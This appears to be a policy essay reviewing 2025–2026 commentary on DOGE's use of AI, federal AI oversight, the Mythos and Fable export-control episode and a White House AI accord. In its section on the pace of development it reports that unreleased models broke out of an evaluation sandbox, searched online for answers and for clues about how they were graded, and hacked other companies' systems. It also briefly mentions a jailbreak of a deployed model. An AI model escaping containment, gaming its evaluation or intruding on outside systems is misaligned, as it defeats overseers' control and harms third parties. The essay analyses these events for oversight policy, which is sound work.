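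In September, Sanders and Schneier (2025) made a similar argument about the federal government in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*. They described DOGE as a project for consolidating power that had automated and saved little. But they argued that technology "is separable from the humans who develop it", and warned that if the left gave up on AI, it would be disarming unilaterally. They wrote that another administration could use AI to translate government services, do preliminary reviews of disability claims, and help immigration judges with a backlog of millions of cases. Under their proposal, agencies would have to disclose each use in detail, as Canada's do, and answer to independent inspectors.

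The real dissenter at the outlet was Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan. In *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government is Wildly Dangerous*, Green (2025) describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency adopted to catch fraud and replace a third of its staff. Suspected fraud rose fivefold and the agency's revenue rose 23-fold, but 93% of the accusations turned out to be wrong, and people waited years to get their money back.

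Three months later, Green (2025) listed three obstacles in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*. First, good test scores don't show that a model can do a real job. Second, a tool has to fit the work. Social workers in Pennsylvania often ignored an algorithm that predicted children's safety over two years, because they needed to know whether a child was safe now. Third, people are bad at telling good AI advice from bad, so human reviewers often approve the machine's mistakes. Explanations make this worse because they increase trust in wrong answers too.

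Of Green's three objections, the one about test scores has held up worst. His example was that AI could not handle security rules, large codebases and maintenance the way a government programmer must, and models have since become far better at such work. The other two concern the people around the AI, and better models do not remove them.

They also bear on Sanders and Schneier's proposals. A preliminary review of disability claims is safer than MiDAS if it only speeds up approvals. If it also flags doubtful claims, a tired official will be inclined to accept the flags, and applicants will face the same risk as claimants did in Michigan. Sanders and Schneier had no specific answer to this beyond disclosure and inspection.

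Sanders and Schneier's example of misuse was DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which was meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They pointed out that Ireland had used people to clean up its old laws without partisanship, and that AI could in theory do the same. But an administration that builds such a tool for tidying up leaves it to the next one, which may want to use it for something else. Translation carries much less of that risk, so it would be a better place to start.

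The two sides disagreed about what a better government should do first, but their positions were closer than their headlines. Green accepted that AI could help if agencies first proved that a tool was reliable and that staff found it useful. Sanders and Schneier wrote that Trump had fired agency inspectors and ignored transparency rules, and that "under these conditions" the public should distrust any executive's use of AI.

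### DOGE in the states

By the fall of 2025 DOGE had dropped out of the headlines. In *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives*, Hendrix (2025) asked Green and Maddy Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, what had become of the idea. Dwyer had counted 29 states, both Republican and Democratic, that tried to set up efficiency programs, and 16 had succeeded. Eleven of the 29 dealt with data and technology, and five explicitly called for AI, for purposes such as streamlining rules and shrinking agencies.

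Dwyer listed warning signs from the federal experience, including secrecy about who worked for DOGE, the use of data for new purposes such as immigration enforcement, and the use of unproven AI in decisions about programs and jobs. In one security lapse, a DOGE staffer emailed unencrypted personal information from the Treasury to two GSA officials. Hendrix recalled the data as "pretty much everybody's Social Security number", but Dwyer corrected him, saying it covered only internal staff.

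Hendrix took up Salvaggio's idea that AI is "kind of an excuse" for politicians and asked, clearly persuaded, whether "it almost doesn't matter what the AI itself does". Green agreed and gave the best example in the outlet's coverage. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, someone wrote code in a single day to sort contracts for cancellation, and DOGE used it. Green said AI was making austerity more efficient and giving officials something to blame when a cut went wrong.

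The charge is unproven for the states, though. Green asked whether they were copying DOGE's methods or only its language, but Hendrix moved on before Dwyer could answer. Dwyer called reducing fraud and waste a "worthwhile effort", and nobody on the program spoke for a state that was attempting it. Hendrix also had "this feeling" that putting people back into government jobs would not be politically popular, even once their opponents had left office. If he is right, a later administration that dislikes DOGE may still keep many of its staff cuts, and will then need AI to run the government with fewer people.

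### What Brookings found

Brookings, which had more data than these writers, concluded in a January 2026 commentary that DOGE may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. Biden's order had started a drive to hire about 750 specialists by September 2025. About a quarter of all federal job listings that mentioned AI dated from 2024 or later, so many of those hired were still on probation when the cuts came. Employees who heard that AI would replace them had reason to stall pilot projects and wait for DOGE to leave. DOGE's handling of personal data also made agencies warier of sharing it.

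Salvaggio had admitted that the coup scenario assumed "a compliant bureaucracy". If Brookings is right, the bureaucracy was not especially compliant.

But the April report complicates the claim. Agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69% in a year and five times the number in 2023. Part of the rise comes from clearer reporting rules, and the lists leave out any uses by DOGE itself. Even so, those numbers show no clear slowdown. At most, adoption would have grown faster without DOGE, and Brookings could not say how many of the new specialists had left. The damage to hiring is clearer. In 2024 the government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills. After the start of 2025, it had posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that required them.

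Brookings also found that OMB had kept more of Biden's system than the revocation of his order would suggest. In April 2025 OMB told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", but it left in place their chief AI officers, their public lists of AI uses and many of the purchasing reforms.

The main change was to the definition of a risky use. Biden's OMB asked agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Trump's OMB asks them to flag "high-impact" systems, which serve as "the principal basis" for a decision. An agency can avoid the newer test by saying that an official also considered something else.

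The effect has been modest so far. Of the flagged uses that Brookings could trace from 2024 to 2025, 85% stayed in the risky category. Thirty-two dropped out, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency cited the "principal basis" wording. Agencies also interpret that wording differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to take systems off the high-impact list, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept systems on the list even though they were not the sole basis for a decision.

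A bigger problem is that agencies do not fully follow the rules that survived. OMB requires them to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact systems, but they left out some of that information for more than 85% of such systems already in use. This supports Green against Sanders and Schneier, whose plan depends heavily on disclosure.

### The end of DOGE and the privacy lawsuits

Musk left at the end of May 2025. That November, OPM director Scott Kupor said of DOGE, "That doesn't exist" (Reuters, *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). He then clarified that DOGE had lost its "centralized leadership" but that its principles "remain alive and well" (Washington Technology, *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team*, 2025). The old Digital Service team kept working across agencies, and two federal employees told Fortune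 (2025) that DOGE itself was still active.

DOGE formally ended on July 4, 2026, the date Trump had set at the start. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reports that DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, far less than the trillion Musk had talked of. Even the lower figure is doubtful, because DOGE's first public list of canceled contracts claimed $16.5 billion in savings, and corrections soon cut that to about $8 billion.

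The lawsuits over DOGE continued after it ended. Most relied on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal records, even with each other. Dwyer had counted at least 16 privacy suits involving eight agencies. In the most advanced case, unions and federal workers sued OPM, DOGE and Musk in February 2025 for giving DOGE's staff access to personnel files. Judge Denise Cote blocked the access that June. On October 20, 2026, she ruled that OPM had broken the act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure.

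The government had argued that the people who got access were OPM employees, which would have made the sharing internal. But the Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) notes that Cote rejected a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers. So the ruling concerns how OPM handled its files and does not make DOGE itself unlawful.

Cote also wrote that the record did not support the idea that "the pursuit of a modernization agenda" had led OPM to open its files so widely and so fast. Trujillo (2026) quotes the passage in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs. The passage is the closest thing to a judicial finding in support of Salvaggio's view that efficiency was a pretext, though it concerns data access at one agency, not AI.

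Other cases are at earlier stages. A judge in Maryland refused to stop an inquiry into whether DOGE defied her orders to stay out of Social Security data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. A judge in Washington has let a proposed class action by federal employees go ahead, Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports.

The fight over government databases has also spread beyond DOGE. In the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of three appeals judges refused to pause a lower court ruling that blocked an expansion of SAVE, the department's system for checking citizenship and immigration status. The government may not use the system for mass voter purges before the midterm elections, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort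 to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*. The two judges ruled against the government partly because it had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing in the lower court.

In the OPM case, Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. The government says none is needed, because no DOGE staff still have access and OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted the data or shared it improperly. The plaintiffs want the court to order the deletion of any copies DOGE's people still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

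## The 2026 order on reviewing AI models before release

After January 20, 2025, no federal rule required AI companies to tell the government what their newest models could do. The issue drew renewed attention in April 2026, when Anthropic launched a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The main worry was hacking. An early version found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

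The White House planned to sign an order on advanced models in late May but called off the event after inviting AI executives to the Oval Office. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributed the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the race with China. On June 2 he signed nearly the same text, but with a review period of up to 30 days instead of 90.

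### What the order asks of developers

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the security of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. Taking part is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building a model, then give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

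The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those other partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described them as the 30 days before public release, which could come much later.

| | Biden's reporting duty, ended January 2025 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
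| What the government gets | Training plans, details of who holds the weights, red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | Reports during development, with no waiting period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks | Serious risks to security in general | Hacking |
| Which models | Those that met technical requirements | Those the NSA selects, using a classified threshold |
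| Power to block a release | None | None |

The new scheme only loosely resembles the old one, although PPC Land wrote that it "closely mirrors" it. Officials can learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading the developer's own results. But they can test models only from companies that agree, and the order has them look for only one kind of danger.

Lau and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the order, "while formally voluntary", went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. That claim is hard to defend, because Biden's order imposed a compulsory duty and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed Safety Institute, was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements.

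Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, called it timid. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. Sanders and CSIS had the better argument on the text alone, but Thierer's looked stronger ten days later.

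### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the order "plausible" but the facts "murky".

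The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them.

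Thierer was reacting to this when he told Politico, in remarks reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the administration's priority had "somewhat apparently shifted to first and foremost taking down Anthropic". He had some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and a presidential memo that month told agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. White House officials also said at first they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible.

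Later events do not fit Thierer's theory very well. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the White House had vetted, and OpenAI complied. It seems more likely that officials wanted a say over every powerful release, and that Anthropic was the company that had refused.

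Thierer's other remark, that the vetting was "not voluntary at all", has held up better. The order rules out mandatory licensing only under "this section", and it leaves the government's powers under export law untouched. Anthropic also had to make promises to get its models back. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company would work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models" and report malicious activity. This private settlement gave Anthropic a broader duty to the government than Biden's order had placed on anyone.

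Tech Policy Press covered this episode more thoroughly than it had covered the end of Biden's order. Hendrix's essay, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, appeared the next day in Tech Policy Press and Just Security. It opened with a June 10 blog post in which Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts. Amodei wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, so the dispute was partly about how they should do it. Hendrix also interviewed Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had organized an open letter against the ban. In the introduction to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Hendrix wrote that the episode was "raising alarms in foreign capitals" about relying on American AI.

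The outlet's best analysis was *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* by Joseph Hoefer (2026), a government relations strategist, who distinguished two approaches to controlling models. A government can restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new. Anthropic in effect took this approach when it said other models could already do the same things. Or a government can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. The first approach keeps controls rare, but officials may get their proof too late, because nobody can "un-export a capability once it has proliferated". The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly every advanced model. Hoefer did not choose between them, but he wanted the government to publish a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

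The White House instead chose not to publish the framework that Trump had ordered in June. On August 4 it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to review the framework. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers objected, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September a coalition urged the White House to publish the framework, noting that Congress was trying to write its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

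There is a decent case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them. That does not justify keeping the procedure secret, such as how long a review takes or what happens to a company that declines one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". That goes a little beyond the evidence, which is mainly one order and one request. But developers that cannot read the rules and remember what happened in June will probably act as if they need permission.

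### Who should set the pace?

A review before release would probably not have caught the problem raised by the summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of hacking challenges. The models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and looked online for the answers and for clues about how OpenAI was grading them. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during evaluations, and Meta reported an incident of its own.

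On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, so that they have time to make the models safe. He promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called for common limits among democracies and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were worried, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought product liability and customers' preference for reliable models gave them enough reason.

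Hendrix summarized the exchange the next day in his newsletter, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026). His wording suggests impatience with leaving the matter to the companies. He referred to "the destabilizing effects of releasing these products into the world without constraints" and wrote a little drily of executives' "vivid imaginations". His newsletter of September 27, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026), is nearly all reporting on Trump's rejection at the United Nations of any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and his agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents. The newsletters and his June essay suggest that Hendrix wants public rules for AI, but he did not say in either newsletter who should decide how fast development goes.

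Paul Barrett took a firmer view. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) called the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and puts off government oversight. He argues that they present themselves as bystanders by asking for national or even global rules, which are hard to get, when Anthropic could slow down its own building, testing and releases. Barrett does not say that AI is safe. He wants Congress to start putting guardrails on present dangers now, such as cyberattacks and fraud. He and Hendrix had argued in a 2023 report on AI risks that this is the way to prepare for extreme dangers.

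Barrett is more persuasive about what the companies could do than about why they don't do it. Amodei's June proposal would have let governments block his own company's products, which counts against the idea that he was trying to forestall oversight. Barrett also cites the theory that executives exaggerate AI's powers to attract investors. The Hugging Face attack counts against that theory, because the models broke out and hacked another company without anyone telling them to.

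In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and David Beier center their case on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. They argued that no company can guarantee either that a model under test will behave or that a sandbox will hold it. Companies could respond by slowing down, but one that does so alone may lose the race for good. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test models, as well as what they release.

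This answers Barrett's advice to "just do it" and explains the executives' behavior without assuming bad faith. Barrett partly concedes the point, since he turns to Congress because he thinks self-regulation is unlikely. MacCarthy and Beier share his irritation with the "distracting media frenzy" about extinction.

The details of the Hugging Face attack support parts of both arguments. By MacCarthy and Beier's own account, OpenAI used weak controls, did not monitor the models, and gave them all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying. OpenAI could have fixed all of that without a law or a treaty, as Barrett would say. The attack therefore does not support the more worrying part of MacCarthy and Beier's argument, that a model could escape from the best available sandbox. But similar accidents at three competing companies suggest that competition was making all of them careless,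 and MacCarthy and Beier have the better remedy for that. Their argument about timing is also stronger, because the harm came before release.

### The accord and its deadlines

The administration's answer was to let the companies police themselves, together. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers. A company should:

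- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems;
- have an internal team check that those controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The first item covers development, so on paper the accord deals with the summer's accidents better than the June order does. Because six rivals promised the same things at once, none has to slow down alone. But the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By contrast, the draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would require audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1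 million a day for each violation.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met with Trump's AI task force, which is led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post.

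At a panel Hendrix moderated in September, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warned that the crisis might produce checkbox certification instead of real oversight. The December terms allow for that. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline before any auditor had examined a model.
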